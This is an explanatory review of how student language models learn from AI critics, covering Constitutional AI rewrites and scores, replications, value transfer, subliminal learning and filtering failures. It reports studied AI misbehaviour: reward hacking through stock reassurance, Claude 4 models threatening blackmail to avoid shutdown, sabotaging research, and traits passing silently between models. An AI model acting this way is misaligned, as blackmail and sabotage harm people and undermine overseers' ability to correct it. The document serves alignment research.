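In one of Bai and colleagues' samples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first rewrite says that theft is unethical and illegal, and suggests food banks. The third critique calls for stronger condemnation, and the rewrite that follows adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though the user never mentioned any, and the last rewrite leaves the law out. A student model trained on this conversation would learn all four rewrites as equally good answers. Without the critiques, its training data would not show that the last rewrite omits the law out of concern for young children.

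Scores also average over principles. Suppose the developer draws two principles equally often, and one favours answer A with probability 90% and the other with probability 30%. The reward model learns the average, 60%, which is a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if both principles favoured A at 60%, so the student gets the same signal whether the principles conflict or weakly agree.

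Unlike scores, the rewrites supply a complete example of an acceptable answer, which a student that has only ever complied with harmful requests might almost never write.

Later developers have kept the same basic format. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a model lists the changes an answer needs and then rewrites it, but the fine-tuning data again contains only prompts and revised answers. In *Thomson* (2026), the training data also includes the original answers. Experts edit or rewrite a model's answers to fit a constitution, other models produce further rewrites, and DPO trains the student to prefer each rewrite to the original. This shows the student what changed, but still not why. Training on written reasons, or on the text of a constitution, is a separate method.

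### Results of the two stages

Crowdworkers held conversations with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. After the revision stage, the 52-billion-parameter student was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model. It was less helpful than both the helpful-only model and a model trained with human feedback on helpfulness and harm. It was more harmless than the first of these but less harmless than the second.

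After the scoring stage, the student was more harmless than all of these models and had lost little helpfulness. When the scoring model reasoned step by step before choosing, the student became slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

The student's lead over the human-feedback model comes partly from the instructions to the crowdworkers. Earlier workers had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and the human-feedback model had learned to give them. In the new tests, workers had to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless. That change doesn't explain why the student improved on its own revision stage, because the rewrites were rarely evasive either.

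Bai and colleagues also varied the revision procedure, and measured the rewrites with reward models trained on human feedback:

- **More rewrites.** Harmlessness scores rose with every round, while helpfulness scores fell. On inspection, the first rewrite removed most of the harm. The researchers caution that high scores from these reward models are less reliable.
- **More principles.** Using more principles made no clear difference to harmlessness. The researchers expected more variety in the rewrites, which would give reinforcement learning more to choose from, but they did not measure it.
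- **No critique.** Asking directly for a rewrite worked less well in small models. In large ones it made almost no difference.

Many of the 16 principles overlapped and described harm in general terms, which may be why their number didn't matter. The model could have based its rewrites on a broad idea of harmlessness that it already had. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a student can learn a particular principle from rewrites.

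The results without critiques also suggest that the large student lost little by not training on critiques. Although the critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, the rewrites were generally less harmful than the original responses. Training on such critiques could have taught the student to make unfounded criticisms.

Small models depend more on the critique. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters after disabling their tendency to refuse. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques included suggestions for improving a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm but added a warning and left the dangerous content in place. The researchers did not train on these rewrites, but a model trained to imitate them might well learn to add warnings instead of refusing.

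### Kind words for everyone

Too much training in the scoring stage made some students overly harsh and led others to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one student firmly rejected the idea and then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were.

This is reward hacking. A kind sentence probably raised the score in many conversations, so the student learned to use it everywhere. A principle requiring politeness can't prevent this once it is reduced to a score, because the score doesn't convey the purpose of the politeness to the student.

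Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by using many principles instead of one. When the scoring model reasoned step by step, it usually gave its choice a probability close to 100%, and the student's replies became more extreme. Softening the labels by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. A 99% label corresponds to a reward gap of about 4.6, while a 60% label corresponds to a gap of only 0.41. They judged these changes mostly by reading the outputs.

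### Stacked stages

The student's improvement in the scoring stage shows how much scoring adds after revision. It doesn't show that scoring works better than revision, because the student had already trained on the rewrites and wrote both answers in each comparison, and the experiment had no student trained by scoring alone.

The researchers used revision to prepare the student for reinforcement learning, changing the kinds of answers it gave so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration and less time. Reinforcement learning also had about 965,000 prompts that the revision stage had not used, so the extra training may account for some of the gain. A fair comparison would train two copies of one model with the same prompts and the same critic, one on rewrites and the other on scores.

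### A replication with a smaller model

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages with Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as the original model. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 of its own rewritten conversations. In the scoring stage, GPT-4o picked one answer from each pair the model wrote, and Zhang used DPO to train the model on about 5,000 of these choices.

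| Measure | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| Conversation quality, first turn (out of 10) | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Conversation quality, second turn (out of 10) | 5.28 | 4.28 |

The student became much safer, but average conversation quality fell by 9.8%, mostly because of the second turn. Some replies also ended in a loop, repeating a polite closing line and "Have a great day! :)". Zhang traced this to the revision stage, where many rewrites contained repeated emojis. The student had apparently learned a surface pattern of repetition that had nothing to do with any principle.

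The scoring stage didn't remove the student's habit of repeating itself, perhaps because GPT-4o was choosing the less harmful answer and repeating a farewell isn't harmful. DPO may have made the habit worse, since the students Misra and colleagues trained with DPO also tended to repeat themselves. Zhang reports no results for the student between the two stages, so we can't tell how much each stage contributed to the gain in safety or the loss in quality. Zhang suggests that small models may be unable to improve themselves this way, but it would be simpler to test first whether removing the emojis from the rewrites fixes the problem.

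### Imitating the stronger model

In Zhang's replication, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the revisions and a much stronger model did the scoring. This makes scoring look better than it would if the same model had done both. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) found that this kind of mismatch explained nearly all the benefit of AI scores in training models to follow instructions.

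Several base models were each trained in three ways, using the same prompts. The first version imitated GPT-3.5's answers. The second imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's choices between answers to the rest. The third imitated GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 also judged the final test, which should have favoured the second version.

Adding GPT-4's choices improved students that imitated GPT-3.5, by more than 10 percentage points for most models. But with every base model, a student that just imitated GPT-4 did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the choices, the choices added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

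A toy problem with 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best, suggests one reason. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Even with 500,000 scored pairs, the student improves less than it would by copying the teacher, because its own samples include hardly any of the best answers.

That can't be the whole explanation, since in the main experiments one answer in each pair came from the teacher. The base model seems to matter too, because swapping training pairs between a Mistral model and a weaker Llama model changed each model's score by only 2.6 points. The Mistral model scored 71.1% after training on pairs that included its own answers and 68.5% with the Llama model's pairs. The Llama model scored 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's.

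The finding applies only partly to *Constitutional AI*, where Bai and colleagues did not use a stronger outside model for scoring. A milder mismatch is still possible, because a model may be better at recognising a bad answer than at writing a good one. Its choices would then be better guidance than its rewrites. *RLCD* (2023) is consistent with this. In its comparison of methods for training the same LLaMA-7B model, AI scoring did better than imitating answers written under a helpful prompt, including when LLaMA-7B itself generated the training data.

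Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI critics. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a very good one, so scoring may still be the better use of a person's time.

### Later tests from one starting model

Recent experiments come closer to a fair comparison. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini revise its answers under 12 principles chosen to be unlike its original training. They then trained one copy of the model to imitate 1,664 revised answers and another, using DPO, to prefer the revised answer to the draft in 1,364 pairs. Both copies answered new prompts without seeing the principles, and GPT-4.1 rated how well their answers followed the principles on a scale from 1 to 5.

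The original model scored 1.68, the DPO student 1.70 and the SFT student 4.60. With the principles written into its prompt, the original model scored 4.55, so imitation did about as well as prompting. Following the study's principles visibly changes an answer, for example by adding a historical parallel from a non-Western culture. A model that almost never does this can learn it from examples, but ranking one answer above another may not be enough to teach it, as Berger and colleagues found with Russian translation.

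The training settings probably explain part of the gap. The SFT student made three passes through its data with a learning-rate multiplier of 2, while the DPO student made two passes with a multiplier of 0.1, so the DPO student may have changed very little. Half of the SFT examples also included the principles in the prompt. Both students learned from rewrites, so the experiment compares two ways of using corrections and doesn't test learning from scores on the student's own answers.

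The SFT student's high score may also be partly superficial. When the researchers had the fine-tuned models critique and revise their own answers, the results could be worse than with an ordinary model. They suspect the fine-tuned models had learned to sound compliant, for instance by naming principles, so the self-evaluation step missed real faults. If so, the model that gave the 4.60 score could have missed some of them too.

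In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) obtained almost the opposite result with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had lost its safety training. They fine-tuned it on 500 examples, each containing a draft, a critique and a revision, then trained it with GRPO using scores from a checklist of 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harm. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on four of their tests.

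| Test | Original model | After 500 revision examples | After scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 91.2% | 80.6% | 34.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 85.0% | 67.3% | 13.0% |
| ALERT | 40.9% | 61.2% | 15.3% |
| SORRY-Bench | 63.6% | 72.3% | 30.5% |

The stages again built on one another, and the imitation stage, which was meant to teach the student to draft, reflect and revise, was very short. The researchers also counted any reply without a revision as harmful, which may be why the rate of harmful replies rose on two of the tests. The results do show that a student can learn the format of revision while remaining largely unsafe.

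The scoring carries a stronger form of the risk in SCoRe's bonus for self-correction. Dineen and colleagues score the draft and the revision from −1 to 1 each, add the two scores, and then add ten times the improvement. Two perfect answers therefore total 2, while the worst possible draft followed by a perfect revision totals 20. Harmful drafts persisted after training, although the researchers expect longer training to improve them.

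### Keeping the critique

A model can also learn from the critique if the developer leaves it in the training data. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) tested models trained on scores on reasoning problems they had failed in all four attempts. The models corrected some of their answers when given a critique, even one that indicated only whether the answer was right.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Reflect*, trained a student with both the principles and the critique visible. Each training prompt came with 8 to 15 principles drawn from a pool of 125. The student first imitated complete examples, mostly by GPT-4.1, of evaluating, criticising and rewriting a draft. GRPO then rewarded the student when a judge preferred its revision to its draft. To keep the student from earning this reward by writing bad drafts, the judge also compared each draft with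 the original model's answer.

The next table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on principles it had not seen in training. The percentages show how often another model preferred the student's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Original model given the principles | Original model also prompted to critique and revise |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| Imitation, then scores from the original model | 89.2% | 79.7% |
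| Imitation, then scores from a larger model | 94.7% | 86.9% |

The student applied new principles better after imitation alone than with prompting, and training on scores improved its performance further. The gain was smaller without a larger judge but still substantial, so imitating a stronger critic explains only part of it.

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with the original Constitutional AI procedure and compared it with a copy trained by their own method, which teaches the model to critique. When both models had new principles in their prompts, the judge preferred the copy's answers 77% of the time. The figure was 72% for medical principles and 59% for financial ones. The copy also drafts and criticises every answer before giving it, so some of its advantage may come from this extra work when answering.

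## Do models take on the critic's values or only its habits?

Bell and colleagues trained student models to critique their own answers. The students could follow principles they had not seen in training, but each prompt stated those principles. Value transfer requires a student to follow the right principle without being told which one applies.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training data didn't cover. The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT without becoming as accurate. Evidence that a model has taken on its critic's values therefore has to come from tests it can't pass by style alone.

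### Tests that a habit would fail

Suppose one student learns from the supplier email that blame gets in the way of a practical request, while another learns only to avoid harsh words. Both would probably write a tactful note to a colleague whose report is late. Testing models in a new situation rules out the narrowest habits, but it may not distinguish a value from a broad habit like avoiding harsh words.

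A better test uses a case where the habit and the principle lead to different actions. If an insurer asks who caused a crash, the practical answer names the driver at fault. A student model that learned the principle would give that answer, but one that learned only to avoid harsh words might write something vague.

A developer can also train the student further on something else and see whether the behaviour lasts. This shows how firmly the student learned it, but not whether the behaviour reflects a value or a habit, because habits can last too. For example, the repeated farewells in Zhang's replication of *Constitutional AI* were still there after a second stage of training.

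More examples help only if they fit one explanation better than the other. Suppose a student starts out 20 times as likely to learn the habit as the principle, because the habit is simpler. Edits that fit both equally well leave these odds unchanged, however many the student sees. But three edits that are each four times as likely under the principle as under the habit multiply the odds in favor of the principle by 64, making it about three times as likely as the habit. Neural networks don't literally calculate such odds, but for the same reason, a few examples that distinguish the principle from the habit can matter more than thousands that fit both.

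### Opinions from ordinary instructions

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed at many points during training. It used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The paper defines a model's value on a topic as the average of these probabilities over the topic's 50 questions.

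SFT changed these averages early. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its neutral share on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive of immigration, and its neutral share hardly changed.

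The student models picked up the balance of opinion in their data. Among examples that touched on the test topics, 72.3% of the WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions. Neither was designed to teach opinions, and neither contains corrections.

It is less clear whether the students acquired a value. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were neutral because the model had declined to take a position, and the other 38% discussed both sides. A student trained on this data may have learned GPT-3.5's habit of declining sensitive questions, which would count as neutrality under the measure.

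The measure has other weaknesses. In a later experiment, training Llama to prefer answers that opposed racism raised by 18 points the share of its answers classed as supporting racism. The classifier may have counted support for anti-racist measures as support for racism itself. A stance also shows only how a model answers when asked for its opinion, not what it would do when acting on that opinion had a downside.

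### Preference pairs that disagree

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two popular sets of human or AI preferences, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. They describe the resulting changes in stance as minimal. That description fits many of their results, but on climate change PPO raised support by 20 points and SimPO by 27.

They attribute the generally small effect to the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style, so those pairs couldn't teach a student which stance the critic prefers.

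To test this explanation, the researchers had a larger model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. They then took students already trained on WildChat and trained some to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows the average rise in the probability of the preferred stance across the 11 topics, in percentage points.

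| Method | Llama, support preferred | Llama, opposition preferred | Qwen, support preferred | Qwen, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 5 | −2 | 1 |
| SimPO | 17 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| DPO | 42 | 49 | 44 | 23 |

With clearly opposed pairs, DPO changed the students' stances a great deal, so SFT had not made those stances permanent. The researchers conclude that DPO strengthens stances the student already leans towards and only partly shifts the student towards others. The Qwen results fit this, but Llama moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support.

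PPO hardly changed these students, which the paper attributes to its KL penalty. This can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO has no such penalty and also had almost no effect when the preferred answers opposed the topic. The learning rate may matter more. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two methods, and Piskorz and colleagues found that differences in learning rate could outweigh differences in method.

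PPO also trains on the student's own answers, and a student that usually declines to take sides produces few opposing answers for a reward model to favour. The results for students first trained on Alpaca seem to support this, since PPO raised their opposition by about 36 points on average, more than DPO did. However, the published shifts for Llama and Qwen from this starting point are identical on every topic, so at least one set is almost certainly wrong.

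The paper also wrongly states that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO keeps the student closer to the reference model. In the standard objective, a smaller $\beta$ lets the student move further from it.

By the tests above, this is modest evidence of value transfer. The questions were new to the students but covered the same topics as the opposed pairs, and none of them required a choice between following a habit and following a principle. The stances from SFT lasted through ordinary preference training, although that training put little pressure on them.

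### Gemini without reinforcement learning

A comparison of much larger models also suggests that most of a model's safety properties come from SFT. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the SFT stage of their usual training, then compared them with the released versions, which had been through every stage.

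The two versions of each model behaved very similarly. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that looked harmful, and a task where the model had to speed up a program and could cheat to get a better time. The researchers also compared answers to 50,000 real user prompts. They had not expected the similarity and don't claim that it holds for other families of models.

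The experiment shows that RL added little to these behaviours, but it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, since both versions went through pretraining and SFT. It also doesn't rule out an influence from scores. The answers in an SFT dataset often come from an earlier model, and if RL shaped that model, imitating its answers would pass on what it had learned from scores.

### Refusing the bait

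*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare habits with reasons. It reports Anthropic's attempts to train out a serious fault in older Claude models. In one fictional scenario, a model reading a company's emails learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

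The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios in which the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Claude wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only those in which it didn't take the unethical option. They then tested the trained model on three scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Although the training scenarios were very similar to these, the model's rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%.

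For the next dataset, the researchers used the same kind of scenario and again kept only answers in which Claude refused the bait. This time, Claude wrote the answers with an extra instruction, for example to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers removed the instruction before training, much as STaR removes its hints.

In the resulting answers, the model took the same action but explained its reasons more fully. In one scenario, it could win a contest by altering performance data. The model wrote that this would falsify records and that the contest's measure was unfair, and it proposed objecting through the proper channels. Without an extra instruction, it might list the facts and carry on with the assigned work. Training on the answers with reasons reduced misaligned actions to about 3%.

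This is close to a controlled comparison, because the scenarios and actions were alike and the answers differed mainly in their reasoning. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 examples. The instruction may have improved the answers in other ways too, so the reasoning may not account for the whole effect.

### Advice to someone else

Training on scenarios so close to the test lowered the rate of misaligned actions on the test, but it did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which check for a wider range of bad behaviour. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on these scenarios.

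Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. They made it as follows:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, into short sections.
2. For each section, they generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
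3. Claude wrote the user's message, then reviewed and improved it.
4. Claude answered the message, with an extra instruction to follow the constitution.
5. Claude reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

The table shows the rate of misaligned actions on the three test scenarios after training on each dataset.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
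|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Refusals with reasons, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | | 19% |

The advice worked as well as the best scenario data with about 1/28 of the text, and it produced the best overall result in an automated audit. Training on conversations in which the student took no action changed what it did when acting alone.

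In the last row, almost the whole benefit disappeared without the final step, a form of constitutional revision, even though the uncorrected answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. The original *Constitutional AI* rewrites mostly removed harmful content from an answer, but the rewrites in this step also improved the explanation of what the user should do, and the student trained on that explanation.

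Claude Sonnet 4 was the writer, the critic and the student, so the correction didn't draw on a better model's judgement. Claude could already give good advice when shown a passage of the constitution, and training made it follow that advice without the passage. It is less certain that the same method could teach a model a value it couldn't apply even when shown the text.

### How far the evidence goes

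The advice data does well on the test of new situations and fairly well when a surface pattern and a principle conflict. In the blackmail scenario, the model's instructions gave it a goal that blackmail would have served, and nothing in the format of an advice conversation indicates what to do with a stranger's secret.

The right response in all three test scenarios was to refrain from something. A student that had only become cautious would pass them, so a harder test would include cases where doing nothing is wrong. The audits cover a wider range of situations, and the student's explanations also suggest that it learned more than caution. In one sample, it considered five options, including a complaint to management about the rushed timetable, before accepting the shutdown as a legitimate decision.

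A further experiment tested whether the effects of earlier training persist through RL. The researchers took a smaller Claude model at four starting points, three of which included training on documents about the constitution, and trained each one on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The models that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. This is reassuring, but the RL pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. A more informative test would use tasks where the reward has nothing to do with harm, or where misconduct earns more reward. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

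Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research far more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that in an unfamiliar scenario the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction.

They therefore tried to change those expectations directly. They trained models on machine-written documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them about blackmail. The stories describe the character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. Training on a large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better, so they had done more than memorise it.

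Even so, the models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what a character called Claude values without fully adopting those values.

In later work at Anthropic, however, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, since the advice data was the best of many datasets the researchers tried, but it suggests that those results are not typical.

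Training aimed at particular tests can also improve behavior outside those tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery. The agents chose methods by their results on several public benchmarks. For ten faults, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks may have helped, because a habit that improves results on one is less likely to improve results on all the others.

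### Traits in unrelated text

Imitation can also pass on traits that no reader could find in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper of that name. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write number sequences. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal and trained a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

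Cloud and colleagues explain this by the fact that the teacher and the student started as the same model. A simple case shows the idea. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters, and suppose training moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. For any input $x$, the teacher's outputs change by about $J(x)\Delta$, where the matrix $J(x)$ describes how each output depends on each parameter. A student at $\theta_0$ that takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error and a step size $\eta$, moves by

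$$\Delta_{\text{student}} = \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\, \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \Delta_{\text{student}} = \eta\, \|J(x)\Delta\|^2 \;\geq\; 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is. Training on the teacher's response to a request for numbers can move the student towards everything the teacher learned, including its preferences for particular animals. The argument holds only for small steps and when both models have the same $J$. It gives no such guarantee for models with different starting parameters, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between such models.

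Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start helps but isn't necessary. They repeated the number experiment many times with small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did. The last column gives those students' median increase, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the animal.

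| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same start, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different start, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different start and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was real but usually very weak. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language.

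Part of the signal came from number frequencies alone. The researchers counted how often the biased teacher began a sequence with each number, then drew random numbers with the same frequencies. Pythia students trained on these random numbers still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference. OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36%, so more of the signal in OLMo probably lies in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

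Transfer also depends on how far along each model is in pretraining, and the ability to pass on a preference develops separately from the ability to acquire one. Tang and colleagues paired Pythia models from different stages of pretraining and found that a teacher from step 85,000 had more effect on students from later stages than on a student from its own stage. A developer who tests a model only as its own student could therefore underestimate what it passes on to others.

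### On the student's own text

Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation. They trained the teacher to prefer an animal using documents that describe it as the one people love most. The student then continued ordinary web text and other documents, and they screened out anything that mentioned the animal. The student still picked up the preference, including in 26 of 30 pairings where the teacher and student were different models.

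This limits a conclusion from the Spanish-reasoning test by Piskorz and colleagues, in which reverse KL on the student's own text kept the student from picking up a teacher's habit. The two traits reach the student differently because a preference for Spanish shows mainly in how an answer begins, while a fondness for bears can slightly change the probability of many words in any text.

Some of that change appears in the teacher's ten most likely next tokens, which included words related to its animal more than a hundred times as often as an untrained model's did. When the researchers computed the loss from only these ten tokens and excluded 43 animal names, transfer fell sharply. A little remained when the teacher and student were the same model, possibly because related words were still in the loss. So filtering the text is not enough when the student also trains on the teacher's probabilities.

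How strongly a teacher shows a preference doesn't fully predict how much of it the student acquires. Stating the preference at the start of the documents instead of the end produced teachers that were about as biased, but their students acquired much less of the preference. Writing the documents in the first person gave the teacher a stronger preference and the student a weaker one.

These experiments show that a student can acquire a disposition without any example of the behaviour. However, they use small models without instruction training, and a preference for bears is hardly a value. The critic also has no control over which dispositions the student acquires this way, so its corrections may pass on an unwanted one.

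### When filtering fails

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), a follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, found a similar result in Gemini. It studied unwanted traits including date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026, and blackmail in a version of the shutdown scenario. Removing examples of such behaviour from the SFT data often had surprisingly little effect.

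The team took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that showed neither trait, and trained Gemini 3 Flash on different answers to them. The student showed both traits when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely didn't when trained on the answers from Olmo's own training data. Answers from two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave a similar result. The traits therefore came mainly from the teacher's text rather than the prompts.

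The team then looked for the part of the text that caused the traits. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the trait, and using Olmo's for these and Gemini's for the rest removed it. But deleting these prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play.

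When an editor deletes bad answers, the student gets no guidance on those prompts, so its behavior there depends on the rest of the teacher's text. A replacement gives the student a different example to follow. Writing a good answer may therefore remove a fault more effectively than deleting the bad one, which is an advantage of corrections over filtering by score.

The team counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning, partly because the two Gemini models had different starting parameters. That argument is weaker now that Tang and colleagues have found transfer between such models. The student also doubted the date less than its teacher did but blackmailed more. This is harder to explain by subliminal learning, because a simple transfer of traits would make the student resemble its teacher in both.

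Their explanation for the blackmail is that Gemini tends to play along with a story, and that the student learned this from the teacher's role-play. If so, a habit of style caused what looked like a failure of values. A critic checking the role-play answers for bad values might have approved every one.

### How scores can carry values

Most of the evidence so far that training can pass on values comes from imitation, but training on scores can do it too. Kutasov and colleagues report similar results from using their scenario prompts in RL with suitable rewards. They also found that their models' alignment kept improving during RL, even in the model that had not trained on the constitution. However, RL improved the models' recall of the constitution but not their answers to open-ended questions about values.

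The clearest example is a small change to the prompts. Most of Anthropic's RL tasks for harmlessness had been plain conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. The researchers added descriptions of software tools and longer, more varied background instructions, but left the requests unchanged. The tools were of no use for the requests, and a user was always present. Even so, misaligned actions fell slightly but significantly faster in the test scenarios, where the model acts alone and uses tools.

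To see how varied prompts could have this effect, suppose a student decides by a principle in 30% of its attempts and by a habit of refusing in ordinary conversation in the other 70%. A refusal scores 1 and anything else scores 0. In ordinary conversation, the principle and the habit both always lead to a refusal, so every attempt has an advantage of zero and training favours neither.

Now suppose the prompt includes tools, and the student refuses in 90% of attempts based on the principle but 40% of those based on the habit. The average score is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.55$. Attempts based on the principle have an average advantage of +0.35 and those based on the habit −0.15, so training makes the student rely on the principle more often. The grader doesn't need to be given the principle or mention it, but it does have to score cases in which the habit gives the wrong result.

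The same calculation shows that scores can reinforce deciding by the principle only if the student already does so in some attempts. This may be one reason RL worked better after training on the constitution. Scores also reinforce anything else that leads to the right action. A student that refuses because a prompt full of unused tools looks like a test would earn the same reward as one that refuses because the request would hurt someone.

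## What happens when the critic is wrong, weak or absent?

Every critic makes mistakes, and as models improve, more critics will be weaker than the students they train. How much this matters depends on the critic's task. An editor has to improve on the student's draft, whereas a grader only has to recognise which draft is better. For example, a manager who writes clumsy emails can still tell that a draft is rude.

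Suppose the quality of the student's drafts follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. A grader picks the best of $n$ drafts using scores that also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality. The expected quality of the chosen draft is

$$\mu + \rho\, s\, m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, or about 2.5 for 100 drafts. A perfect grader would find a draft 2.5 standard deviations above the student's average. A poor one, with $\rho = 0.3$, would still find one 0.75 above it. Training towards the chosen drafts improves the student as long as $\rho$ is positive, even if the grader couldn't have written any of them.

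A student that perfectly imitates an editor's versions becomes exactly as good as those versions, so it gets worse if its own drafts were better on average. A careful editor avoids this by changing only what they can improve, but finds less to change as the student gets better. The range of the student's own drafts limits what it can learn from scores, since even the best of a million drafts is only about 4.9 standard deviations above the average.

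The robot experiments by Luo and colleagues fit this account, since learning from the decision to intervene helped most when the teacher was weak. A researcher also reports informally, in a reply to the forum post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, that DPO did not damage a model's abilities the way imitating another model's text did, but that it could instil fewer kinds of behaviour.

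### Chasing the score too far

With a real reward model, picking from more drafts can make results worse, which never happens in the bell-curve model. Real reward models become less reliable once the student's output drifts away from the text they were trained on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by replacing human labellers with a "gold-standard" reward model. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised against them, either with RL or by picking the best of many samples. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

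For RL, the gold score followed a simple curve. If $d$ is the square root of the student's KL divergence from its starting point, the gain is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

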